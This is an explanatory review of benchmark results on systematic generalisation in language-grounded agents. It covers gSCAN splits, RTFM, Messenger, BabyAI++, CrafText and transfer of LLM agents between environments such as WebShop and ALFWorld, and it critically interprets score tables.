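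| Split | New in the test | 2020 baseline (%) | Transformer (%) | Without cross-modal attention (%) | GroCoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nothing systematic | 86.5 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 99.9 |
| II | Red squares as target or reference object | 40.1 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 98.6 |
| III | Green squares with blue circles | 86.1 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 99.9 |
| IV | Yellow squares as target | 5.5 | 49.6 | 10.8 | 99.7 |
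| V | Target north of the reference object | 81.4 | 59.3 | 86.3 | 99.5 |
| VI | Target south-west of the reference object | 81.8 | 49.5 | 87.1 | 96.5 |
| Mean of II to VI | | 59.0 | 63.5 | 64.7 | 98.8 |

Removing cross-modal attention raised the score on V from 59% to 86% and on VI from 50% to 87%, but lowered the score on IV from 50% to 11%. The averages of the two versions differ by about one point, so they would look equally good in a table that reported only averages. Which version is better depends on whether the user needs the model to handle new objects or new directions.

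Ordinary test examples would not have revealed the problem either. The version with cross-modal attention scored slightly higher, at about 95% compared with 93% to 94%, on relations that were similar to those in V and VI but present in training. Qiu and colleagues suspected that this version had overfitted, or adapted too closely to details of the training data.

GroCoT generalises to both new objects and new directions. It encodes the row and column of every cell explicitly and lets each stream process its own input between exchanges with the other. With these changes, it scored above 96% on all six splits, which shows that the conflict between the splits came from the earlier model's design.

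Passing a held-out split can also take a lot of data. On most of the gSCAN splits and the spatial ones, the Transformer's scores began to fall sharply with less than about 40% of the training data, which for gSCAN is roughly 144,000 of the 360,000 examples. Qiu and colleagues then removed one noun, one colour and one adverb from gSCAN, which left about 110,000 examples, and the model needed more than 80% of those. That is fewer examples in total, but still close to 90,000 for a vocabulary of fewer than twenty words. A learner that had learned early how colours combine with shapes should need far fewer.

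### Later results on D, G and H

Specialised models had already made small gains on the difficult splits. *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) presented a model that scored 11.5% on D and 1.1% on G, according to Qiu and colleagues. The model in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (2020) averaged 33.6% on H, with a standard deviation of 21 points between runs. Progress on the other splits did not carry over to D, G and H. *Syntax-Guided Transformers* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2023) added grammatical structure to a GroCoT-style model, which scored at least 99.8% on A, B, C, E and F, but 24% on H and 0% on D and G.

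Spilsbury and colleagues greatly improved performance on H. For each test command, their system generates up to 16 similar commands for the same grid, such as pushing the same object while spinning, or pulling it in another manner. A Transformer trained on the ordinary data generates an action sequence for each one. The main model then receives these pairs as worked examples along with the test command. During training, the system keeps reshuffling which symbol stands for which action, so the model has to infer patterns from the examples rather than memorise sequences.

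This method scored 80% on H, compared with 22% for a Transformer without the examples. Without the reshuffling, it scored only 18%. Spilsbury and colleagues attribute the gain to the fact that pulling while spinning follows the same pattern as pushing while spinning, with one symbol exchanged. They know of one better result on H, from a specialised model by Hein and Diepold (2022) that received extra supervision.

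The same method scored 3% on D and 0% on G. Even allowing for any relabelling of the actions, only 6% of the training data match the action pattern that D requires, and only 0.0001% match the one that G requires. When Spilsbury and colleagues supplied ideal worked examples, which could include answers from the test set, the score on D rose to 50% but G stayed at 0%.

The evidence on large language models is thinner and harder to interpret. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) cites a 2023 result of 58% for GPT-4 on a compositional test by Lake and Baroni, with the examples in the prompt sorted by length. That test was purely verbal, and current models are much more capable than GPT-4. Spilsbury and colleagues report reasonable performance from LLaMA 3 with their generated examples, but they trained their main model from scratch to make sure that it had not been exposed to the test data, which is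 hard to ensure with a pretrained model. A pretrained model has also been trained on many sentences about pulling, spinning and moving cautiously, so a pass on G would not show that it had learned an adverb from one example.

Other researchers have combined language models with logic programs. If such a program already contains a rule for finding routes, a high score on D mostly reflects the programmer's work.

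For general-purpose networks that learn only from gSCAN's training data, splits B, C, E and F have been nearly solved since 2021. Split H can largely be solved with generated examples, while accuracy on D and G remains near zero.

### Held-out instructions in BabyAI

BabyAI offers evidence from agents that learn from rewards and observe the world after every step. In *DAIL*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) used its SynthLoc level, which has about 6,000 tasks with instructions such as "put the gray box in front of you next to the blue key". They trained agents on roughly 60% of these tasks and tested them on the rest. The agents learned by offline reinforcement learning, that is, from a fixed set of 125,000 recorded episodes: 50,000 from an expert, 50,000 from an imitation-trained agent and 25,000 random ones.

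CQL, a standard method, estimates the average future reward of each action. DAIL instead estimates the probability of each possible amount of future reward, and also trains the network to match instructions with the episodes that carry them out. The table gives success rates on the held-out tasks, averaged over three training runs.

| Type of task | CQL (%) | DAIL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 98.8 | 99.0 |
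| Go to | 88.9 | 91.3 |
| Pick up | 71.9 | 87.6 |
| Put next to | 27.6 | 49.1 |
| All | 72.6 | 81.7 |

DAIL's overall score of 82% again combines very different results, from near-perfect on doors to about half on "put" tasks. The low score on "put" tasks is mainly due to their difficulty, not their novelty. DAIL succeeded on 57.9% of "put" tasks from the training set, only about 9 points more than on new ones. CQL's generalisation gap on "put" tasks is close to zero (25.6% on familiar tasks and 27.6% on new ones) because it had not mastered the familiar ones.

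How much the scores show about systematic generalisation also depends on which tasks were new. If tasks were split at random between training and testing, an agent tested on "pick up the red key" would probably have trained on many similar tasks, such as picking up a red ball or going to a red key. That would be an easier test than gSCAN's, where a whole class of combinations is missing from training.

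### What a pass on one split says about another

Results can differ even between splits that look alike. B and C both involve a new pairing of colour and shape, yet GECA scored 79% on C and 35% on B. For C, it could create the missing phrase "red square" by swapping words, but the training data for B repeatedly referred to yellow squares without naming their colour, and the examples GECA added were too few to outweigh this. Hill and colleagues found that richer environments help agents to recombine verbs and objects, so results can depend on the environment as well as on the words.

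Success on one split is good evidence about performance on another only if there is reason to think that both require the same ability. The Transformer's success with yellow squares, red squares and relative sizes suggests that it can identify objects from new descriptions. These results provide almost no evidence about whether it can produce an unfamiliar sequence of actions.

Averaging over splits does not solve this problem, because the average depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. Qiu and colleagues' Transformer averages 60% on splits B to H if each split counts equally, but 28.5% if each test example counts equally, because D and G have by far the largest test sets. Neither average is close to the model's score on most of the splits.

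A common reply to the low scores is that people are not perfectly systematic either, which is a fair objection to treating anything below 100% as a failure. A person pulling an object while spinning might well lose count somewhere in 43 actions, and exact-match scoring would give no credit for the actions they got right. Ruis and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people generalise systematically, but they did not test people on gSCAN, so the benchmark has no human score for comparison.

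But a person who loses count while pulling should lose count about as often while pushing. The control test measures that kind of error, and the Transformer made almost none on it. Human fallibility could explain a score of 90% on both tests, but not a drop from 99.95% to 22% when "pull" replaces "push", or to 0% when the target lies to the south-west.

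## New game rules, goals and wordings

In gSCAN and BabyAI's original levels, the text only states the task. The rules of the world never change, so an agent can learn them by practice. RTFM, Messenger and BabyAI++ change some rules from episode to episode and describe the current ones in a text. An agent cannot tell from the grid alone, for example, which sword defeats a fire monster.

Each rule has a form and values. "Arcane weapons beat poison monsters" has the form "weapons of type X beat monsters of type Y" and the values "arcane" and "poison". One kind of test pairs values in new ways but keeps a form the agent has practised many times. A harder test would use a new kind of rule, such as "poison monsters die in water", which requires the agent to lure a monster instead of fetching a weapon. An agent that copes with new pairings can look up facts in a text and act on them, but it must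 also cope with new kinds of rule to learn how an unfamiliar world works by reading about it.

### RTFM

Zhong and colleagues illustrate RTFM with an episode in which the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. The document has seven sentences in random order, and the agent needs two of them. One lists goblins, jaguars and lynxes as members of the Order of the Forest, and the other lists fanatical and shimmering weapons as the ones that defeat fire monsters. The grid holds a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer, so the agent has to pick up the sword and attack the goblin. A trained agent took the sword in the fifth frame, dodged the bat and beat the goblin in the eleventh.

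Because the bat and the hammer are present, an agent has to read the document to know which monster to fight and which weapon to use. According to the document, arcane weapons defeat poison monsters, so the hammer would be the right weapon if the bat were the target. An agent that chose both its monster and its weapon at random would win about 25% of games, and one that identified the right monster but chose its weapon at random would win about 50%.

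The training and test games share no complete assignment of monsters to teams and weapon types to elements. The table shows 2019 results on the simplest version, which has stationary monsters and one-to-one assignments. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Agent | Training games (%) | New assignments, 6 × 6 grid (%) | New assignments, 10 × 10 grid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| txt2π | 84 | 83 | 66 |
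| FiLM | 49 | 49 | 32 |
| Convolutional network | 24 | 25 | 13 |

All three agents received the document. The convolutional network attaches a summary of the text to each cell of the grid. FiLM, a standard method in BabyAI, uses the text to rescale the features it extracts from the grid. txt2π, the model Zhong and colleagues proposed, searches the document repeatedly for information relevant to the goal and the objects in view. Removing any one of three parts of txt2π reduced its score to 49%. These reduced versions often picked up a random item and then attacked the correct monster, so they reached 49% by using part of the document successfully.

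The standard deviation of txt2π's score is 21 points. Four runs near 94% and one near 47% would produce about that spread, so the agent in one run may never have learned to choose the weapon.

In this version, txt2π won almost as often with new assignments as with those it had trained on. The gap was wider in the full game, where monsters move, teams have several members and the document consists of varied English sentences. When txt2π trained on the full game from the start, it won 23% of its training games on the small grid. When Zhong and colleagues added the complications one at a time, it won 65% of training games and 55% of games with new assignments. On the large grid, it won 61% and 43% respectively, while people could win consistently. Some losses had little to do with reading, because the weaker agents sometimes ran from monsters until time was up.

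Zhong and colleagues also built a smaller game based on rock-paper-scissors, in which the document might contain the rules that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The agents could play games with new arrangements of familiar letters without further training. The evidence is weaker for letters absent from training. Agents trained on the original letters learned the new games faster than untrained agents did, but they received further training on those games, so this was not a zero-shot test.

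### Messenger

Messenger's grid shows symbols instead of words, so an agent has to use rewards to learn that "canine" and "mongrel", for example, both refer to the dog symbol.

Hanjie and colleagues designed the training games so that agents could not always match words to symbols by counting how often they appear together. The dog, bird and fish appear in training only as a trio, so the word "dog" occurs equally often with all three symbols. The agent has to approach one of the characters and see whether the result fits the manual. Other characters appear in many different groups, which makes counting much more useful.

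In every stage, the test also uses new pairings of characters with roles. If a dog is the goal in a test game, no dog is the goal in training. The same applies to the character that holds the message. There are 44 training games and 32 test games, and the test manuals use descriptions the agent did not receive in training.

In stage 1, three characters stand still, two steps from the agent. In stage 2, they can move, and every training game has one that chases the agent, one that flees and one that stays put. A test game may have any mix, such as three chasers. Stage 3 adds enemy copies of the message-holder and the goal, so the agent has to tell a fleeing mage from a chasing one, but it does not test new mixes of movement.

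EMMA, the agent that Hanjie and colleagues proposed, matches each character's symbol to sentences in the manual and replaces the symbol with information from those sentences before choosing an action. The part that chooses actions can therefore learn how to deal with goals in general, without having to learn separately what to do when the goal is a dog. The table gives win rates on the test games from 2021.

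| Agent | Stage 1 (%) | Stage 2 (%) | Stage 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| txt2π, from RTFM | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Matching by word counts | 66 | 41 | 2.7 |
| EMMA without attention | 6.7 | 4.7 | – |
| List of roles instead of a manual | 18 | 5.2 | – |
| Correct matching supplied | 97 | 87 | 80 |

In stages 1 and 2, txt2π won 98% and 94% of its training games but almost none of the test games. A random agent would win 7.8% and 2.1% of training games in these stages, so txt2π probably did worse than chance on the test games. This is likely because it had memorised the characters' roles. Every test game gives the message and goal roles to characters that never had them in training, so an agent that relies on memory goes to the wrong character.

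txt2π had done well on new assignments in RTFM, where the generator has more than two million environments to draw from. With only 44 games, memorising the roles is a workable strategy in training. Whether an agent learns to consult the text therefore seems to depend partly on how many different assignments it trains on, though the two games differ in other ways too.

An agent can score poorly on this test for reasons other than poor reading. One comparison agent received no English, only a list of symbols showing which character had which role. It won 89% of training games in stage 1 but only 18% of test games, where familiar characters had new roles.

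In Stage 3, EMMA won only 22% of its training games, so novelty cannot explain most of its failures. An agent that was given the correct description for each character won 80% of test games, close to the 84% won by human experts, who could see abbreviated names on the grid. The main difficulty was therefore matching descriptions such as "fleeing" to movements.

EMMA also handled new words fairly well. It won 75% of stage 2 test games with synonyms absent from training, while the word-counting agent won 8.5%. EMMA reads the manual with BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, which probably already represented "airliner" and "plane" similarly. The result is therefore good evidence that the whole system tolerates new synonyms, but much weaker evidence that it learned this through reinforcement learning.

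### Newer results on Messenger

*Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) combines matching like EMMA's with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. Its agent, LED-WM, trains on these predictions. The agent also tracks whether each character is moving towards or away from it, which helps it match the character to words such as "chasing".

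LED-WM won 100% of test games in stage 1, 52% in stage 2 and 35% in stage 3. CRL, an agent from 2023 designed to avoid memorising roles, scored 88%, 76% and 32%. Dynalang, which has a world model but does not explicitly match sentences to characters, scored close to zero.

LED-WM's 52% in stage 2 is lower than EMMA's 85% from 2021, but EMMA had trained on stage 1 first and LED-WM had not. Nguyen and Lee list 95% for EMMA, which is its win rate on training games, so the comparison is easy to misread.

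LED-WM's difficulty in stage 2 came almost entirely from new combinations of movements, each of which was familiar on its own. A variant of the test also has new roles and wordings, but keeps the mix of one chaser, one fleer and one stationary character. LED-WM won 97% of these games, 45 points more than in the ordinary stage 2 test.

Training on only one mix may be the cause. MESSENGER-WM, a later version of the game, has more than one mix in its training games and tests agents on new ones. On it, LED-WM averaged 1.16 points out of a maximum of 1.5 when the mixes, roles and groups of characters were all new, and 1.31 when only the groups were new.

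### BabyAI++

*BabyAI++* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adds coloured floor tiles to BabyAI. A tile may, for example, be a trap that ends the episode, a sticky patch that takes three actions to leave, or a slippery patch that counts as only half a step. The colours change meaning between episodes, and a text explains their current meanings. Training leaves out some pairings of colour and effect. In one level, green tiles are never traps during training but can be in the test.

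The test mixes familiar and new pairings, so its scores understate the effect of new pairings. The table gives success rates over 1,000 episodes. The agents in the last three rows received descriptions of the tiles and combined them with the image in different ways.

| Agent | Go to red ball, training (%) | Go to red ball, test (%) | Put next, training (%) | Put next, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
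| Image only | 95.8 | 93.7 | 46.1 | 52.1 |
| Text joined to image | 96.4 | 92.3 | 42.7 | 45.9 |
| FiLM | 98.6 | 85.5 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| Attention | 97.5 | 94.2 | 65.4 | 68.3 |

FiLM had the best training score on the red-ball level but the worst test score, 13 points lower. Cao and colleagues suspect it memorised whole sentences instead of learning what the words meant. The other agents lost two to four points, and there was no clear drop on the harder level, which none of them had mastered.

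The agent that saw only the image succeeded in 94% of red-ball test episodes, so the level barely requires reading. An agent can often walk around the coloured tiles without knowing what they do. On a second red-ball level with more effects, FiLM scored 85.5% in the test with accurate descriptions and 83.9% with meaningless filler text, while an agent without text scored 84.6%. These differences are within the margin of error. Cao and colleagues concluded that their agents had not achieved true language grounding, and that the environment did not guarantee that an agent needed it. High scores in BabyAI++ are therefore poor evidence of reading, although FiLM's drop shows that an agent can come to depend on familiar descriptions.

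### CrafText

CrafText keeps the game's rules fixed and varies the goal. Volovikova and colleagues report 476 goals in the published paper and 496 in an earlier version. The goals cover building shapes, placing objects relative to landmarks, doing things in a set order, and reaching ordinary game achievements such as making a pickaxe. A program checks after every step whether the agent has reached the goal.

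One training goal is to place a stone one block to the left of a furnace. The test of new wordings keeps this goal but might call the furnace a "smelter" or a "foundry". In the test of new goals, one goal is to place a furnace four blocks above a stone. All the parts are familiar, but the object, landmark, direction and distance have all changed, so a failure does not show which change caused it.

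Volovikova and colleagues trained four agents for 48 hours each on tasks of medium difficulty. PPO-T uses PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and represents the instruction as a vector from a pretrained language model. PPO-T+ receives a plan written by GPT-4 instead of the original instruction. FiLM uses the instruction to modify how the agent processes the image, and Dynalang learns to predict future images and text.

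| Agent | Training instructions (%) | New wordings (%) | New goals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-T | 40 | 36 | 22 |
| PPO-T+ | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| FiLM | 43 | 35 | 26 |
| Dynalang | 15 | 5 | 10 |

PPO-T kept nine-tenths of its training score on new wordings and just over half on new goals. PPO-T+ did best on new goals but lost more than PPO-T when the wording changed, perhaps because GPT-4 wrote different plans for reworded instructions. The 5% reported for Dynalang may be a misprint, since Dynalang scored at least 9% in three of the four task categories. It may also have needed more than 48 hours of training, because it has to learn a world model as well as a policy.

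Success rates differ widely between individual wordings, which the averages do not show. For a line of two crafting tables, the success rate was 85% with the instruction "Make a line of 2 blocks using table". It fell to 46% when the instruction asked for a "row of 2 pieces" and a "crafting station", and to 33% for a "sequence of 2 blocks" and a "crafting platform". The goal is the same in all three cases, so the difficulty of building the line cannot explain the difference. Researchers run similar rewording tests on robot policies.

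Scores on new goals are harder to interpret because some goals are more difficult than others. Success was 78% for a line of two crafting tables but 20% for a line of three. If the new goals are more difficult than the training goals, part of the drop in success is due to difficulty rather than novelty. Comparing the agents with one trained on the new goals would separate the two effects.

Volovikova and colleagues also tested three language models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters and no training in CrafText, on the easy tasks. Given a description of the scene, the models completed 15% to 21% of single achievements and 6% to 9% of new combinations, compared with 87% and 43% for PPO-T+. These were small models from early 2025 with a basic prompt, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

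### New values and new kinds of rule

None of these tests presents a new kind of rule in the text and asks the agent to follow it without further training.

| Test | What is new | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| RTFM | Which monsters are on which team, and what defeats them | Monsters, weapons and teams; 32 sentence templates; the steps needed to win |
| Messenger | Which character has which role; descriptions; mixes of movement in stage 2 | Twelve characters, three roles and three types of movement; the aim of the game |
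| BabyAI++ | Some pairings of colour and effect | The colours, the effects and the tasks |
| CrafText, new wordings | Phrases and synonyms written by GPT-4 | Goals and game rules |
| CrafText, new goals | Combinations of objects, places and sizes | Twelve types of task; game rules |

RTFM's test games have new dynamics in the formal sense, as Zhong and colleagues say, because the same action can have a different result when the assignments change. But the same procedure, looking up the monster and then the weapon, wins every game. Hanjie and colleagues made a related criticism, that unseen games in RTFM are essentially a problem of working out which state the agent is in.

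Looking up values is still a useful ability. A warehouse robot, for example, might need to read each morning which shelf holds which product, but never encounter a new kind of rule. A test like RTFM would be roughly right for such a robot if the test's documents resembled those in the warehouse. But RTFM's results do not support the broader claim that an agent could read the manual of an unfamiliar machine and operate it.

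Two further experiments by Hanjie and colleagues come closer to testing new kinds of rule. In one, they added traps to Messenger, which took a point from the agent, and gold, which gave it one. An agent that had already learned Messenger adapted faster than one starting from scratch, but the manual did not mention the new objects, and the agent learned about them from rewards. The experiment therefore shows that earlier training helps later learning, but it is not evidence about reading.

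In the other, they changed the form of the sentences. A quarter of the manuals contained a negated description, such as "the mage is not the message", so the agent had to work out the mage's role from the other two descriptions. EMMA also trained on such manuals, but it won only 59% of stage 2 test games, with a standard deviation of 33 points across three runs. If it had lost every game with a negated description and still won 85% of the others, it would have scored about 64%. So in at least one run, the negated sentences seem to have disrupted games with ordinary manuals too.

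## Whether results carry over to another environment

The tests described so far changed the layouts, word combinations or rules but kept each agent in the environment where it had trained. Moving to a different environment raises two questions. One is whether a network design that fails to generalise in a grid world would also fail if trained from scratch in a 3D room. The other is whether training an agent in one environment improves its performance in another without further training.

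### One task in a grid and in a 3D room

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, studied the question about designs by keeping a task's logic fixed and changing the environment. Their agent was deliberately plain, with a convolutional network for the image, a recurrent network for the words, another recurrent network as memory, and no special parts for combining words.

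The putting task has ten objects and a bed. During training, the agent practises lifting all ten objects but puts only three on the bed. In the test, it is told to put one of the other seven on the bed, which pairs a familiar verb with a familiar noun for the first time.

In the grid version, the agent sees the whole 9 by 9 room from above. It picks up an object by stepping onto it and delivers it by walking to the bed. In the 3D version, the agent has a first-person view and 26 actions for moving, looking around and handling objects. A third version uses the grid with a 5 by 5 view that stays centred on the agent. The table also includes a colour-shape task, in which the agent must find, for example, a red ball after training on other red objects and other balls. Each figure is an average over five trained agents.

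| Task | Environment | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting | Grid, seen whole from above | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Putting | Grid, view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Putting | 3D room | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Colour-shape | Grid, seen whole from above | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Colour-shape | 3D room | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On the putting task, centring the view closed most of the gap between the grid and the 3D room, even though it made the training task harder. Results varied a lot among the five agents in each grid condition (a standard deviation of 0.14), so the difference between the two grid versions is only just statistically significant. The difference between the 3D room and the original grid is clearer.

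A 5 by 5 view also hides part of the room, and having to remember hidden objects might have helped the agent to generalise. To check this, Hill and colleagues tried a centred view large enough to always show the whole room. Held-out accuracy was 0.64, so the benefit came from the centring. When the agent is always at the same place in the image, an object two cells to its left looks the same wherever the agent stands, so the agent does not have to learn about each position separately.

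On the colour-shape task, agents in the 3D room scored only six points higher, a difference that could be due to chance with so few agents (p = 0.20). How much the environment matters therefore depends on the task.

Hill and colleagues also used the colour-shape task to compare an agent that acts in the environment with a classifier that sees a single image. The classifier had nearly the same network as the agent, but it received only the first image of an episode and had to predict whether the named object was on the left or the right. It got 80% of new combinations right, while the agent, which could walk towards the objects, got 100%. Hill and colleagues attribute the difference to the many views of each object that an agent gets as it moves. The classifier was also slightly worse on the training combinations (95% against 100%), but that gap is too small to explain all of the difference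 on new ones. gSCAN models, which receive the grid only once, are closer to the classifier than to the agent.

The number of words in training also mattered. In the negation task, the room holds two objects, and an instruction such as "find something that is not a box" applies to only one of them. The agent learned to find every object by name but practised negation with only some of the names. Hill and colleagues then tested it on negated instructions with eight other names.

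| Names negated in training | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

With six names, the agent scored below the 0.50 expected from choosing at random, because it tended to go to the object it was supposed to avoid. Hill and colleagues suspect that it had learned "not a box" as a label for the other five objects, which works perfectly in training but doesn't help with a new name. With 100 names, such lists would be much harder to memorise. Generalisation was worst for the agent with the perfect training score and best for the agent with the lowest.

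Language may not be the main source of this kind of generalisation. In another grid task, agents had to collect all four objects of one type and avoid four of another. Some agents received the name of the correct type, while others had to find it by trial and error. After allowing for unlucky first guesses, both groups scored well above chance on new colour-shape combinations, and the gap between them nearly disappeared with more training. A good score on new colour-noun pairs may therefore partly reflect how an agent processes images rather than sentences.

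### What one result shows about a design

A network that fails to generalise in a grid world may still generalise if it is trained on different examples or given a different view. The same network design did much better in the putting task with a different view, and in the negation task with more names. A researcher who had tested only six names might have concluded that networks of this kind cannot learn negation.

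The agent's viewpoint matters when comparing results from different benchmarks. BabyAI always shows the agent what lies directly ahead, so the agent has a fixed place in its own view. RTFM and Messenger show the whole grid from above. If a design handles new combinations better in BabyAI than in Messenger, differences in viewpoint, language or rules could explain it.

One success is enough to refute a claim that a kind of network cannot generalise. When Hill and colleagues trained the agent to place about twenty objects instead of three, it placed new objects correctly over 90% of the time in the 3D room. But this does not show that the design would generalise in other environments. As they point out, lifting an object in their simulation hardly depends on its shape, so an agent that can lift a book can lift a vase with much the same movements. With a robot hand, the movements would depend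 much more on the object's shape.

### One design in five environments

Most new designs are tested in the environment that inspired them. In SILG, Zhong and colleagues trained one design, called SIR, on five environments: RTFM, Messenger, ALFWorld, tasks from the dungeon game NetHack, and Touchdown, in which an agent follows written directions through Google Street View. They converted the street images into grids of symbols. The network had the same core in every environment, with a different output layer for each type of action, but they trained it separately in each one.

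They then added components that other researchers had proposed. The table gives success rates for the basic design, the best variant in each environment and the best earlier agent built for that environment.

| Environment | SIR (%) | Best variant (%) | Specialised agent (%) | Human expert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTFM, first stage | 88.8 | 99.2 | 83 | 100 |
| Messenger, first stage | 0 | 31 | 85 | 100 |
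| NetHack tasks | 23.8 | 25.4 | – | 78.1 |
| ALFWorld, new instructions | 21.0 | 23.6 | 40 | 100 |
| ALFWorld, new instructions and rooms | 16.0 | 16.6 | 37 | 100 |
| Touchdown, symbolic | 9.7 | 14.9 | – | 61.5 |

Zhong and colleagues describe the shared design as comparable to specialised ones in most environments, but the table clearly supports this only for RTFM. The shared design did far worse in Messenger. The comparison in ALFWorld is unequal because the specialised agent learned from demonstrations, and the other two environments had no earlier results in this form to compare against.

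The added components are more informative. Attention from objects to sentences, which had made EMMA successful in Messenger, reduced overfitting there but made the agent learn less well in most other environments. This attention builds each object's representation entirely from the text, so it is a handicap when the text leaves something out. A pretrained language model also helped only in Messenger. An extra view centred on the agent, which Zhong and colleagues trace to Hill and colleagues, made little difference outside NetHack, and its gain of 1.6 points in NetHack was smaller than the variation between training runs. Zhong and colleagues suggest the view was redundant because SIR already receives each cell's position relative to the agent.

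A memory of earlier states was the only component that helped in most environments, with Messenger the exception. So a component that raises the score in one environment is unlikely to be a general improvement unless it has also helped in others.

SILG also includes one test of trained agents. Zhong and colleagues took agents trained on ALFWorld's text and ran them in the matching 3D rooms, with an object detector supplying the descriptions. On new instructions, the basic design's success rate fell from 21% to 11% with a perfect detector and 3% with a real one. When the rooms were also new, it fell from 16% to 0.7% and 0.3%, respectively. They conclude that learning from symbols can transfer to images, but these figures show almost no transfer to new rooms, even with perfect detection.

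### Language models trained in one environment and tested in others

A language model can move to another environment without any change to the network, so Xi and colleagues could train it in one of their five environments and test it in all of them. The environments were BabyAI, ALFWorld, the simulated shopping website WebShop, SearchQA, where the model answers questions with a search engine, and TextCraft, where it works out how to craft Minecraft items. The table gives scores for the 7-billion-parameter model, with those from the training environment in bold.

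| Training | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Training raised the score by an average of 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average gains were 51 and 3.3 points.

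Individual results varied much more. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points. In the example that Xi and colleagues analyse, the untrained model pasted the customer's whole request into the search box, while the trained one searched for the key details.

Training on BabyAI lowered the larger model's WebShop score by 18 points. Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every turn, and then did worse without it. The larger model's other results fit this explanation. After training on TextCraft, it scored 38.3 on WebShop, and further training on BabyAI reduced that score to 23.0. But the smaller model, trained with the same lists, improved on WebShop from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation. Training on a version of BabyAI without the list would test this explanation directly.

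Training in any of the other environments raised the larger model's BabyAI score by 6 to 13 points. Practice at shopping and web search teaches a model nothing specific about coloured balls and keys, so the gain probably came from more general habits, such as choosing an action in the required format and using the result in the next turn. A higher BabyAI score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become better at relating words to objects.

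ALFWorld scores were harder to improve by training in other environments, and training on SearchQA lowered them by 10 points. Xi and colleagues point out that ALFWorld accepts only exact commands and returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid one. If a model chooses the right place for an apple but words the command wrongly, this reply doesn't show what the mistake was, so ALFWorld scores partly measure command syntax.

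The weak transfer matters less when further training is possible. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, the larger model scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than after training on TextCraft alone, and lost only 0.2 points on WebShop.

### When training makes other scores worse

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found more losses than gains. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld (ScienceWorld), a text simulation of laboratory tasks. The original model almost always failed in WebShop and SciWorld, leaving little room for a further drop, so they prepared two starting models. They trained one briefly with reinforcement learning on WebShop, and the other on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

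The table shows success rates for the second starting model before and after reinforcement learning, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Sokoban (%) | SciWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
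| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

With one starting model, all twelve scores outside the training environment fell. With the other, four of six fell and two rose by less than two points.

Xi and colleagues used different models from Liu and colleagues and a partly different set of environments, and no experiment shows which difference explains the contrast in results. One plausible reason is that Liu and colleagues started with models already trained in some of the test environments, which could lose those skills, while the models of Xi and colleagues still had room to learn the basics of acting over several turns. In both studies, the average effect on other environments was either negative or small compared with the gain in the training environment.

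The demonstrations protected the skills they covered. Training on Sokoban cut the WebShop score by 56% for the model without demonstrations but by only 11% for the model with them. Sokoban was not among the demonstrations, and after training on WebShop, the model with demonstrations lost over a third of its Sokoban score, while the other model lost nothing.

Liu and colleagues also compared models that wrote out their reasoning before each action with models that acted directly. After training on ALFWorld from the first starting model, the agent with reasoning completed 73% of ALFWorld tasks and the agent without it completed 77%. On WebShop, they scored 15.2% and 0.8% respectively. Someone who saw only the ALFWorld scores would have judged the agent without reasoning slightly better, with no sign that it would fail almost completely on WebShop. Leaving out reasoning caused the largest drops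 in performance, though reasoning did not help in every combination of environments.

### Which environments preserve other skills

Liu and colleagues ranked the four training environments by how well a model trained in each one did in the others. SciWorld came first, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Realism did not explain the order. SciWorld's tasks resemble ALFWorld's chores more than they resemble Sokoban's abstract puzzles. Yet a model trained on Sokoban scored 13% on SciWorld, compared with 10% for one trained on ALFWorld.

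They propose two features instead. One is the amount of information in each state, measured by the average length of its description, which was 1,572 characters in ALFWorld and between 2,851 and 3,114 in the other three environments. The other is planning complexity, measured by the average number of steps per attempt, which was 33.9 in WebShop and between 42.0 and 44.0 in the others.

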